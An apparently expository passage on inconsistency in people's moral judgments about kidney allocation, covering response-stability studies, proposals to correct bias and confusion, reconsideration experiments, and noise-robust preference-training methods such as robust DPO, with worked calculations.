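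Goel and colleagues used the transformer's verdicts on pairwise comparisons to work out a single weight for each type of character. They then added up the weights on each side of 350,000 real scenarios and compared the totals. The results agreed with the transformer 92% of the time, compared with 78% for always guessing the more common side. This suggests that an additive replacement would reverse roughly 8% of the transformer's verdicts. Some of those reversals could be due to interactions. Others may only show that the weights were not the best ones, since they came from simple comparisons and not from a fit to all the scenarios.

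Both networks learned from the pooled answers of many people, without information about who gave each answer. Their predictions can reveal interactions that are common in a population, but they can't show whether one person's surprising verdict is a slip or a sincere dissent. Replacing individual answers with these predictions would be an extreme form of pooling, with B set to zero.

### When the replacement is worse than the original

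Dawes noted that additive models work well when each factor always pushes in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. A respondent who gives weight to dependents only when a patient would gain at least ten years comes close to meeting this condition, so an additive model will get most of that person's verdicts right. Most of its mistakes will involve patients with few years to gain.

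Suppose the model fits this respondent with a compromise weight of 0.7 per dependent and a weight of 0.1 per year of life gained. Patient A would gain 5 years and has one dependent, while patient B would gain 8 years and has none. The model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.8, so it predicts A with a probability of 60%. The respondent chooses B because, in their view, A's dependent doesn't count. If the survey asks only once, this answer doesn't stand out, because the model gave B a 40% probability. The researcher then replaces it with A, the model's prediction, and loses a deliberate judgment.

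Showing the respondent the comparison five times would expose the mistake. If the respondent chooses B every time, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. One such case could still be luck, particularly in a large survey, but several involving patients with few years to gain would be evidence of the interaction.

Researchers can also test whether replacement helps overall. They need the model's error rate on held-out questions, which played no part in fitting it, and the rate at which people contradict themselves when they see those same questions twice. As before, let e be the swapping error, and let m be the share of questions on which the model picks the patient the person doesn't really prefer. Then:

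held-out answers mispredicted = e + m × (1 − 2e)

repeated answers contradicted = e + e × (1 − 2e)

The two lines are the same except that the first has m where the second has e. So the model is right more often than the recorded answers if and only if it mispredicts held-out answers less often than people contradict themselves.

The example in the second section fails this test, because the model mispredicted 22% of the judge's new answers, while the judge contradicted only 18% of their own earlier answers when asked again. Replacing the judge's answers with the model's would have raised the error rate from 10% to 15%. The data would still have looked cleaner, because the model always gives the same answer to the same scenario.

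The test assumes that slips are independent, so it can't detect mistakes that people make every time. If slips are more common on some questions than others, the comparison still works but gives less weight to the questions with the most slips. The test also needs a lot of data. With 60 held-out answers, the margin of error on a misprediction rate of 22% is about ±10 points, which is too wide to judge the model for one person. Researchers will usually have to combine answers from many respondents, then look separately at groups whose views differ from the majority's.

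If the model fails, the next step is to add the interaction suggested by the repeated answers, refit the model, and check whether it predicts new held-out answers better. If the misprediction rate in that example had fallen from 22% to 14%, the model's own error rate would have dropped from 15% to 5%, and replacing the person's answers with the model's would have halved the number of mistakes.

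## Which changes of verdict should be corrected, and which kept?

A fitted model treats any departure from a person's usual rule as a slip, even when the person has reconsidered. Someone who never changes a verdict may also be repeating a mistake. We therefore need to separate noise from both bias and considered changes. Bias is a steady influence that the person wouldn't accept as a reason. A considered change is a new verdict that the person reaches for a reason and would stand by.

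### Different causes, identical answers

Suppose two people see patients A and B from the first section six times, and both choose A three times and then B three times. One is undecided and tosses a coin each time. The other starts by ignoring how many hours each patient could work, then decides that being able to work is a sign of a good life after the transplant, and switches to B for good. Someone tossing a coin has a 16% chance (10 in 64) of switching exactly once in six showings, but only a 2% chance in ten, so more repeats would help tell the two people apart.

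More repeats would not reveal a bias. Suppose a third person always chooses A because B's obesity puts them off, although they would say that weight shouldn't matter. A fourth also always chooses A, but because they believe obesity makes the operation riskier. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* describes reliable judgments as those that respond only to factors we endorse as morally relevant. By that standard only the third person is biased, but a researcher who sees only their choices can't tell the two apart.

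### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues looked for different kinds of change by sorting the 404 participants in their kidney survey into four groups. They split them at the median on both response stability and model stability, which is the agreement between models fitted to different sessions.

| Answers | Models | People | Use of factors across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few factors at first, then more reliance on the most important one |
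| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More factors at first, then a similar narrowing |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many factors throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most factors throughout, with large shifts in their weights |

"Unstable" here means below the median, so about half the participants would get that label no matter how steady everyone was. The narrowing is also modest. In the two groups with stable answers, the correlations between session number and the entropy of a person's weights were −0.23 and −0.19, so session number accounts for about 5% and 4% of the variation in entropy.

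People with unstable answers but stable models may face many close decisions, because they weigh many factors in much the same way each time. Their changes of verdict most resemble the noise that statistical corrections assume.

The largest group, with unstable answers and unstable models, is harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may treat each scenario separately or may answer more randomly. Random answers would lower both stability scores, make people seem to use every factor, and make the weights jump between sessions, and the researchers observed all three in this group. These people also answered faster than those with unstable answers and stable models. The correlation of 0.74 between session number and the shift in their weights is weaker evidence of changing values than it appears, because the shift is measured as a running total, which can never fall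 and would tend to rise with each session for anyone.

The sorting may also be flawed, because the published formula adds up model stability over consecutive pairs of sessions. Someone who completed three sessions has two terms in the sum, while someone who completed five has four. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who left early were more likely to count as unstable.

### Tired, or settled?

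Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the narrowing among people with stable answers. These people may have grown mentally tired and fallen back on the factor they cared about most. Or they may have worked out their preferences as they chose, moving from a complicated rule to a simpler one they prefer.

The right correction depends on why people's verdicts changed between sessions. The early sessions are the better record of their values if they grew tired, but the later sessions are better if their preferences were still settling.

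Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off in between, though boredom with the task might not. Comparing answers from the start and end of each session could help show whether tiredness is the cause. If it is, people should use fewer factors towards the end of a session and more again at the start of the next, a recovery that settled preferences would not produce.

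Participants who finished all five sessions also scored how much each factor had influenced them. These scores matched the weights inferred from their choices less closely among people with stable answers, apparently because those people named more factors than they used. This is at most weak evidence that they were taking a shortcut they wouldn't defend, since the difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05) and two other comparisons, based on rankings and written descriptions, found no significant difference. People could also be right that a factor matters to them even if it rarely decides a case. For example, someone who looks at dependents only when the years of life gained are close will name both factors, but a model fitted to their choices will give nearly all the weight to years.

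How to treat the two groups with unstable answers also depends on why their answers change. If their preferences haven't formed yet, Keswani and colleagues recommend showing them more scenarios and waiting. If they deliberately weigh many things in each case, an AI could follow their current preferences while pointing out the inconsistencies to them. The researchers conclude that choices alone rarely show why a person's answers changed, and that surveys also need to collect reasons.

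### Forming a view while answering

The earlier interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, did collect reasons. In 2024 the researchers asked 20 Americans which factors should count, then had them think aloud through three choices between kidney patients. Four changed their minds about whether a factor was relevant while explaining it. With so few interviews, the true rate among similar people could be from about 6% to 44%.

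Six people said they were unsure about their judgments. The researchers didn't ask for confidence ratings, so this count includes only people who mentioned being unsure. Four said they needed more information, which might change their answer.

One of the three comparisons was essentially the choice between patients A and B, and 12 of the 20 participants chose A. One participant felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longest. Another chose A because ten more years would let a child grow up with a parent, then added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A third, who admitted to being indecisive, chose B for the extra years of life. A survey would record all three choices as firm.

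These interviews are good evidence that some people are still forming their views when they answer. They don't show that the revised view is better, and they can't show that it lasts because each person took part only once. Having to explain a choice may favour considerations that are easy to put into words. The participant who came round to counting work hours may have discovered a good reason to do so, or may have persuaded themselves in the course of explaining their choice.

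### Correcting people by their own standards

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose predicting what people would say if they were not ignorant, confused or biased. Their example is a transplant surgeon, woken at 3 a.m., who has a few minutes to decide which patient gets a kidney. They argue that correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias doesn't impose an outside standard, because nearly everyone already criticises other people's moral judgments on the same grounds.

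The researchers first survey the public, doctors and hospital administrators about which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then clarify the list, merge duplicates, add features that ethicists consider important, and check the result with new participants. Next they write cases in which the features conflict and ask people to choose between the patients or toss a coin. They fit a model to each person's answers and test it on new cases before correcting it for the three kinds of error.

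**Bias.** In preliminary surveys, the vast majority of respondents said that a patient's chance of a kidney should not depend on their race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, politics, wealth or reliance on government assistance. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave such features out of the scenarios and the AI. They acknowledge that this may not be enough, since a postcode can reveal a patient's race or wealth. So they would also compare the chances of patients who are otherwise alike, such as a black patient and a white patient, and correct any difference.

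Deleting a feature from the model can leave its influence in place if participants were able to see or guess it. Suppose a respondent favours wealthy patients by 0.5 points and gives no weight to whether a patient can work full time. In the survey, 80% of patients who can work full time are wealthy, compared with 30% of the others. A model that omits wealth will favour patients who can work full time by about 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.25 points, so it will keep much of the bias as a preference for those patients. The researcher needs to include wealth when estimating the weights and remove its contribution only when predicting verdicts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also note that detecting a bias requires data on the forbidden feature.

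Researchers can test whether ignorance affects a verdict by giving participants different amounts of information. If the verdict changes and participants agree that the new information is relevant, the informed verdict is closer to their real values. The idea comes from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who claimed that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

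**Confusion.** Researchers can show the same person patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature a lot of weight only when there are nine, the others may be confusing them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may be hard to distinguish confusion from a legitimate response to context. In their example, having five children might count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. If the conviction appears only in the longer description, researchers could mistake a sensible interaction for confusion and "correct" it by restoring the weight on children. A better test would lengthen the description with unremarkable features that both patients share. If the verdict still changes, context is a less likely explanation.

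Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also consider several objections:

- *No objectively correct answer exists for an AI to find, and an AI can't understand what it is like to be a patient.* They reply that it may be possible to build human concerns into an AI without assuming that those concerns are universal or objectively correct. What an informed, rational and impartial person would say is only evidence of what is right.
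- *The public is often wrong, so experts should decide.* They reply that public concerns can be valid even when experts don't share them, and that the public pays for public hospitals.
- *Doctors will lose the skill of judging for themselves, and nobody will notice the AI's mistakes.* They call these dangers overblown and say the benefits outweigh them. They offer little evidence for this, though they do insist that the doctor should make the final decision.
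- *Some bias will remain.* They agree, but say that this is no reason not to do better than people do now.

Another problem is that the list of forbidden features reflects what most people think. If a respondent sincerely believes that reliance on government assistance should count, removing it corrects that person by the majority's standard and not their own. To use people's own standards, as promised, the researcher would need a separate list for each respondent. The problem is worse for dependents and criminal records, on which the surveys found no consensus.

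In the interviews, three participants seemed to want this kind of correction. They worried that they were biased towards certain factors, for instance because they were parents, and hoped an AI might be more objective.

### Letting people correct themselves

Researchers could instead show people their inconsistencies and let them decide what to change. *Fallible but improvable* (2026), presented at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's meeting in Utrecht, tested this with pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. In the main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs on a six-point scale and then rated them again. The inconsistency score is the sum of the rating differences within the five pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 25.

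| Second round | Average score before | Average score after | Average reduction per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Both cases on one screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen, after a consistency prompt | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

The prompt showed people their first answers and asked whether those answers were consistent. Putting the cases together clearly helped (p < .001), but the prompt's added benefit was not statistically significant (p = .069). That benefit also looks smaller on other measures. The average score fell by 42% without the prompt and 46% with it, and people fully resolved about half of their inconsistent pairs either way (52% without the prompt, 51% with it).

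One likely reason is that seeing two cases side by side already makes a mismatch easy to spot. Another is that people are poor at checking their own judgments. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments in the UK in which people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own. In the reconsideration study, people who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some left it in place, and some people became more consistent without ever acknowledging a problem.

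Across all three conditions, people reduced 63% of their initial inconsistencies, left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse. The 63% somewhat overstates the improvement, because it covers only pairs that started out inconsistent, and chance alone would bring some of those ratings closer together. The overall score is a fairer measure because it also counts pairs that started out consistent and became less so.

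### When asking again changes the view

A lower inconsistency score doesn't mean that people's judgments have improved. If someone rates two equivalent cases 2 and 5, changing the ratings to either 2 and 2 or 5 and 5 reduces the score to zero.

The researcher also has to be right that the cases are equivalent. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren et al., 2017) studied two versions of the trolley problem. In one, flipping a switch diverts a train from five people towards one. In the other, the switch drops a man off a footbridge into the train's path, which also saves five. When people judge the cases separately, most approve of the first act and reject the second. This fits the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect.

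When participants considered the two cases together, they abandoned that principle. Some approved of acting in both cases because it saves more lives, and others disapproved in both because acting causes harm. Either way they became more consistent, but they may have dropped a distinction that many philosophers defend, perhaps partly because people find it hard to put into words. Barak-Corren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a large majority couldn't justify judging the two kinds of case differently.

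*Moral preference reversals* reports that when people judged the acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they judged the acts together, the order reversed. Neither format is neutral, so a researcher can't assume that the joint judgment is correct.

In an experiment with 607 Americans, Pillai and colleagues found that seeing the same report of a wrongdoing several times can also affect people's moral judgments of it. A survey that repeats its scenarios may therefore change the views it is meant to measure.

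### Asking again or correcting statistically?

Statistical corrections avoid this last problem if they need only one repeat, and they cost much less than a second round of reflection. They also work when people can't see their own mistakes. But they treat every change of verdict as an error, so when people change their verdicts after careful thought, the corrections overestimate how careless they are.

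The timing of the repeat can help. In the housing survey described in the first section, 88% of repeated answers matched within a session and 79% matched across sessions. If all the mismatches within a session were slips, the swapping error was 6.4% and slips would produce mismatches 12% of the time. Let c be the share of preferences that changed between sessions. Then:

0.21 = 0.12 × (1 − c) + 0.88 × c

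This gives c = 12%. A researcher who used the 79% figure to correct for slips would estimate a swapping error of 11.9%, nearly twice as high, and would adjust an observed effect of 10 points to 13.1 instead of 11.5. The calculation assumes that people didn't remember their first answers. It also can't show whether people thought about their changes before making them. In the sacrificial dilemmas discussed earlier, many changes didn't last a week. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated kidney comparison twice per session, so the same calculation should be possible for moral judgments.

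Asking people again can correct a systematic mistake that no formula would detect, such as a reaction to wording. Unlike statistical correction, it also lets people explain themselves. But in the reconsideration study, more than half of the original inconsistency remained after the second round. It makes sense to use statistics for slips and save the second round for conflicts that the person can judge, such as a factor that affects their choices even though they said it shouldn't. Researchers should keep both sets of answers, because the change may be an effect of the format.

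### What should the corrected data represent?

These methods can't determine what the data should represent. One option is what people actually say. The main advantage is that nobody else decides which parts of a person's morality are mistakes. Elections similarly count the votes of people who know little about the candidates. But if a person says A on Monday and B on Thursday, somebody has to choose between the two answers or record both. Even a strict defender of this view would presumably want to correct a mis-click, because the person didn't mean to give that answer.

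Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer what people would say if they made no errors. They compare this to linguistics, where a slip of the tongue doesn't count as part of a speaker's knowledge of the language. This is persuasive for forgetfulness and inattention, but less persuasive for "excessive emotion", which they also list as an error. A respondent who feels angry about a patient's violent crimes may be distracted by the anger, or the anger may be how they recognise that the crimes matter. Deciding how much emotion is excessive requires a moral judgment that the respondent might not share.

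The third option is what people would endorse on reflection. Keswani and colleagues lean towards this when they argue that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes of mind and ignore arbitrary ones, and that people will trust it less if it doesn't. This option is appealing because the person makes the final decision, but the result depends on how they reflect. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, while thinking about their intuitions didn't have the same effect. Philosophers don't offer a standard procedure for this reflection. Paulo (2019) observes in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* that most advocates of reasoning from cases are not very explicit about how to resolve inconsistencies.

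The three options can give different verdicts for the person who always rejects patient B because obesity puts them off. They say A, but without the bias they might say B. On reflection, they might decide that obesity matters after all because it makes surgery riskier. That could be a discovery or an excuse for the original reaction, and the person may not know which.

The surgeon in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example doesn't have to decide in advance whether a changed verdict should be corrected or kept. If the AI predicts a different verdict from the surgeon's own, the surgeon can think again or call the ethics committee. Researchers preparing training data have to choose a label, unless they go back and ask the respondent.

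## What difference do inconsistency and its correction make to a trained model?

Once researchers have a label for every comparison, training adjusts a model until it gives those labels a high probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for one comparison is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the recorded choice)

Each label pushes the gap between the two patients' scores toward the patient it names, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gives that patient. If the model gives patient A a 95% chance, a label of A pushes with a strength of 0.05, and a label of B pushes the other way with a strength of 0.95. At that probability, if A is the right answer, one wrong label cancels 19 right ones.

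Random mistakes therefore move the fitted scores closer together. In the first section's example, a patient with two dependents leads by 1.8 points and is chosen 86% of the time. If a tenth of the labels flip at random, that patient's recorded share falls to 79% and the fitted lead to 1.3. With one dependent, the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.32. The same patient stays ahead in both cases, so with enough data, a model that only has to name a patient will make the same choices as it would without the flips. But a model that also has to report how close the decision is will report clear cases as closer than they are. If flips are more common in some comparisons than in others, the relative weights can change too.

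### Error rates for stable and unstable people

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model on their kidney survey:

- a Bradley-Terry model whose scores come from a small neural network instead of a weighted sum
- a neural network that predicts the choice directly
- GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned to predict choices from a text listing the differences between the patients

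A separate version of each of the first two models was trained for each participant on 80% of that person's answers and tested on the other 20%. GPT-2 was trained on half of all participants' pooled answers and tested on the other half.

The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants with unstable answers and unstable models than for participants who were stable on both measures. The two groups that were stable on only one measure fell in between, about 11 points below the least stable group. The direct network showed similar differences. For GPT-2 the gap between the most and least stable groups was only 5 points, but its error rate was higher than the two networks' in all four groups. GPT-2 had no information about who was answering, so it made the same prediction for everyone and will always mispredict a person with an unusual view, however stable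 that person is.

Part of the 16-point gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They sorted people partly by model stability, and answers that are hard to fit both lower model stability and raise the error rate. Also, 12 of the 60 questions in each session came from the six repeated comparisons. Unless the researchers removed these, some test questions also appeared in the training data, which makes consistent people easier to predict.

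Keswani and colleagues also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, when the Bradley-Terry network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, its error rate rose with the number of answers since training. When it was trained on the second session, the rise was of borderline significance (p = 0.06).

The rise in error was small. For models trained on the first session, the published regression implies an increase of about 4 points between the first ten and the last ten of the 240 later answers, compared with about 2 points for the most stable group. But the two groups already differed by more than 10 points at the start, so most of the extra error was there from the beginning. This suggests that slips and close calls matter more than gradual changes in people's values, at least over two weeks.

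### Why some error is unavoidable

Suppose someone who is shown the same comparison twice gives the same answer 76% of the time. As the first section showed, this happens if they pick their favoured patient 86% of the time. A model that always predicts the favoured patient will be wrong whenever the person picks the other one, so it can match only 86% of their new answers.

Even 86% is optimistic, because it assumes that the person wavers equally on every comparison. At the other extreme, they might answer 52% of comparisons the same way every time and the other 48% at random. Their repeated answers would still match 76% of the time (0.52 + 0.48 × 0.5), but the best possible model would also be right only 76% of the time. The ceiling is therefore between 76% and 86%. A model could exceed it only by using information outside the scenario, such as the person's mood or what they answered a minute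 ago.

A model can therefore score poorly while knowing a person's views well. If it identifies the favoured patient in 90% of comparisons and the person picks that patient 86% of the time, it will match this share of fresh answers:

0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 79%

Only 7 points of the 21-point error come from the model's mistakes. Raising its accuracy about the person's settled views from 90% to 95% would raise its score against single answers by less than 4 points, so testing against single answers instead of settled views understates the benefit of better labels.

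The same applies to the gap between stable and unstable participants. If the least stable group departed from its favoured answers 10 points more often than the most stable group, there would still be a 10-point gap between the groups even with a perfect model of each person. Keswani and colleagues don't estimate how much of their 16-point gap is unavoidable.

### Training with a known flip rate

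Replacing a person's answers with a fitted model's predictions changes the labels before training. Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes the loss.

Much of this work concerns chatbots, which learn from comparisons between whole responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss as the Bradley-Terry model, but a response's score depends on how much training has raised the logarithm of its probability, so developers don't need a separate model to score responses.

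Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted this loss to labels that flip at a known rate ε, which plays the same role as the swapping error. If the recorded choice is A, the loss is:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss if A − ε × loss if B] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

With a flip rate of 10%, the loss for the recorded choice gets a weight of 1.125 and the loss for the opposite choice gets a weight of −0.125. Suppose the correct label is A. The recorded choice is then A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. On average, the loss for A has a weight of 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 and the loss for B has a weight of 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, which is the same loss that correct labels would have given.

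An older remedy, label smoothing, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. The difference is large. If A's true share is 86% and flips have reduced it to 79%, a flexible model with plenty of data will learn these probabilities:

| Loss | Fitted probability of A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 79% |
| Label smoothing at 10% | 73% |
| Robust DPO at 10% | 86% |

Label smoothing makes a model less confident, which can stop it from memorising mistakes, but it adds to the shrinkage that the flips caused. Robust DPO reverses the shrinkage, and its result is the same as the corrected share from the section on repeated questions. It therefore also corrects easy comparisons too much and hard ones too little, because it uses a single flip rate for both.

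The negative weight also creates a risk. As a model becomes more certain of a recorded choice, the loss for the opposite choice grows without limit, so subtracting it lets the total fall without limit. A flexible model that is given each comparison once can keep reducing its loss by becoming more certain of every label, including the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by assuming that scores are bounded.

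Noise also increases the number of comparisons needed, by a factor of about 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.9 at 14% and 25 at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels at random. With the robust loss, its reviews averaged 0.99 on a measure of positive sentiment, compared with 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. But the researchers had first removed pairs of reviews with nearly equal scores, so every flip was a clear mistake, whereas most changed answers in moral surveys come from close comparisons.

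The second experiment used conversations with a chatbot and an assumed flip rate of 10%. For the larger of two models, robust DPO improved the win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing. Some of those conversations involved harmful requests, but neither experiment tested whether the method recovers people's moral verdicts.

### Letting the flip rate vary

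Some people make more mistakes than others. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a separate reliability for each annotator, meaning the share of that person's labels that are correct. They combine it with the model's current prediction to work out how likely each label is to be right:

confidence = p × r ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice and r is the annotator's reliability. If the model gives B a 14% chance and an annotator with 90% reliability chooses B, the confidence in that label is 59%. If the annotator's reliability is 70%, the confidence is 28%, and training then pushes the model towards A. The method uses these confidences as soft labels, sets each annotator's reliability to the average confidence in their labels, and repeats the process as training continues.

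Cao and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses from 227 human annotators. The trained models' win rates, adjusted for response length, rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for one base model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for another. They did not test it on moral judgments, where it could treat sincere dissent as error. If most people favour parents and one respondent never does, that respondent's labels will often contradict the shared model, so their estimated reliability will fall even if they never change an answer. A survey with repeated questions allows a better measure, because researchers can base each person's reliability on how often that person gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

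Other methods let the flip rate depend on the comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents one that predicts the chance of a flip from features of each example. In tests on language-model responses, this method beat ordinary DPO, label smoothing and robust DPO at every flip rate. For a moral survey, one of these features could be the amount of conflict between factors, but the estimates would still be only as good as the model of how people make mistakes.

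Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead give each comparison its own weight. A weight of 1 means that training trusts the label, 0.5 means that it ignores the label, and 0 means that it reverses the label. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model strongly contradicts the label. They fine-tuned a small language model on 19,852 comparisons of chatbot responses and flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the result to a model that ordinary DPO had trained on unflipped labels:

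| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, treats each label as partly correct, partly flipped and partly tied. Both PLC-DPO and the new method did better with flipped labels than ordinary DPO did with unflipped ones.

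These win rates don't show that either method found the wrong labels. PLC-DPO did about as well as the new method, although its corrections were no more likely than random ones to land on flipped labels. The new method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others, so at least half of the labels it flagged hadn't been flipped. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels. They may have corrected mistakes in the original data, or they may have made training less sensitive to individual labels. The reason may not matter much for a chatbot, but a researcher who wants to know what people think about kidney patients needs the labels to be right.

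Luo and colleagues also prove that a single answer can't reveal a flip in a close comparison. Suppose a researcher knows the true scores and thinks a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible test will still misclassify it with this probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^gap)

That is 14% when one patient leads by 1.8 points and 40% when the lead is 0.4 points. Asking the person again can overcome this limit, but a better algorithm can't.

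People waver most on close comparisons, so flipping labels uniformly at random is a poor imitation of moral inconsistency. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates noise more realistically. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, and they flip more often when the two are similar in strength. The paper reports that its training method performed well despite this noise, but the test did not involve moral verdicts.

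### Soft labels, smaller weights and missing cases

When people split 60–40 on a comparison, researchers can keep the split as a soft label, give the comparison less weight, or drop it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights each annotator's vote by their estimated reliability, measures how divided the weighted votes are, and reduces the influence of "ambiguous or controversial comparisons". Selective DPO, which Cao and colleagues describe, drops examples that are too difficult for the model, even if their labels are correct. Both methods were designed for language-model responses, not moral verdicts.

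Dropping hard cases is risky when those are the cases the AI will have to decide. For example, a survey might have 1,000 comparisons. In 900 of them, one patient has both more dependents and more years to gain. In the other 100, one patient has more dependents and the other has more years to gain. Any model that gives both factors a positive weight will pick the right patient in all 900 easy comparisons. Only the 100 hard comparisons give much information about how many years a dependent is worth.

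If the researcher drops the hard comparisons, a model that values a dependent at one year will choose the same patients in the remaining comparisons as a model that values a dependent at thirty. Errors on hard comparisons may also go unnoticed. If about a tenth of comparisons are hard, a model that gets 99% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones right will be 94% accurate overall, and 99% accurate if the researcher has dropped the hard ones from the test as well. Yet a hospital would need the model mainly for hard comparisons, since it would hardly need an AI to choose when one patient is ahead on every factor.

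Down-weighting is a milder version of the same thing. Suppose the weight is 1 − entropy ÷ 0.69, so that a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 1 and an even split gets 0. A 60–40 comparison then gets 0.03 and a 95–5 comparison gets 0.71, so a hundred 60–40 comparisons would have about as much influence as three unanimous ones. Down-weighting does little harm if the model can represent the person's real rule, because the easy comparisons will fit well whatever value it gives a dependent. But if the model is too simple, perhaps because it leaves out an interaction, training will settle on a compromise that fits the easy comparisons best.

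A soft label keeps hard cases in the data and trains the model to treat them as close. If the model gives A a 95% chance and the label is 60%, training lowers A's probability, whereas a hard label for A would raise it further. Soft labels are therefore the safest of the three when hard cases matter, but a label of 60% doesn't show whether people disagree, are undecided or sometimes make mistakes. A soft label based on repeated answers also requires asking many questions, and one based on a fitted model inherits that model's errors.

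### Can a model learn when people are undecided?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) did use moral judgments, comparing people's choices between kidney patients with those of language models from 2024 and 2025. Across 14 comparisons, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. The 17% includes both disagreement between people and inconsistency within individuals, so a model could resemble a typical person and still misrepresent the population.

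The models mostly agreed with people on comparisons that nearly everyone found easy. On the controversial comparisons from Boerstler and colleagues, most models often favoured the patient that the majority of people had rejected. The models' consistency did not make them accurate about hard cases.

When the researchers added the option to toss a coin, people chose it much more often than the models did. Replacing it with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of the models.

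Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on the decisions of 132 people, using the first 30 of each person's 40 answers for training and the last 10 for testing. The best of the four was Qwen-3-14B:

| Model | Accuracy without a coin option | Accuracy with a coin option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B before fine-tuning | 58.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B after fine-tuning | 76.7% | 65.8% |
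| Small neural network | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | 77.6% | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning helped the language model a lot, but it still did no better than two much simpler models. This may mean that all three were close to the best possible score for a model that has to give everyone the same answer. The data set has no repeated questions, so nobody can tell whether they were.

The fine-tuned models also learned to toss coins, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice. That may still be better than chance. If people tossed a coin in a fifth of cases, 80% of the tosses by a model that tossed at random would be wrong. The fine-tuned models also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. The prompts didn't identify the respondent, so the models could not learn that one person is torn over a case that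 another finds easy.

Dickerson and colleagues suggest that models may need to learn the whole distribution of people's choices, not just the most likely answer, which would amount to using soft labels. They did not test this or any correction for noise.

### Using a few careful answers to correct many quick ones

Most of these methods have to assume something about how mistakes happen. Researchers can avoid this if they have a small set of labels that they trust. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed a method for cheap AI-generated labels that differ systematically from human ones. They obtain both kinds of label for a small set of comparisons and use the difference to correct the loss on the large set:

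debiased loss = loss on the large set − (loss with cheap labels on the small set − loss with trusted labels on the small set)

The same idea works for a simple average. Suppose 10,000 quick answers to kidney comparisons favour the patient with dependents 60% of the time. For another 500 comparisons, researchers collect both a quick answer and a settled one, obtained by asking the same person many times. In these 500, the quick answers favour that patient 62% of the time and the settled answers 70%. The corrected estimate is 60 − (62 − 70) = 68%. If the two kinds of answer disagree on a fifth of the 500 comparisons, the margin of error on the correction is about ±4 points.

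If the small set has a different mix of comparisons from the large one, the researcher also has to reweight it. For instance, if hard cases make up half of the large set but only a quarter of the small one, each hard case in the small set should get a weight of 2 and each easy case a weight of 2/3.

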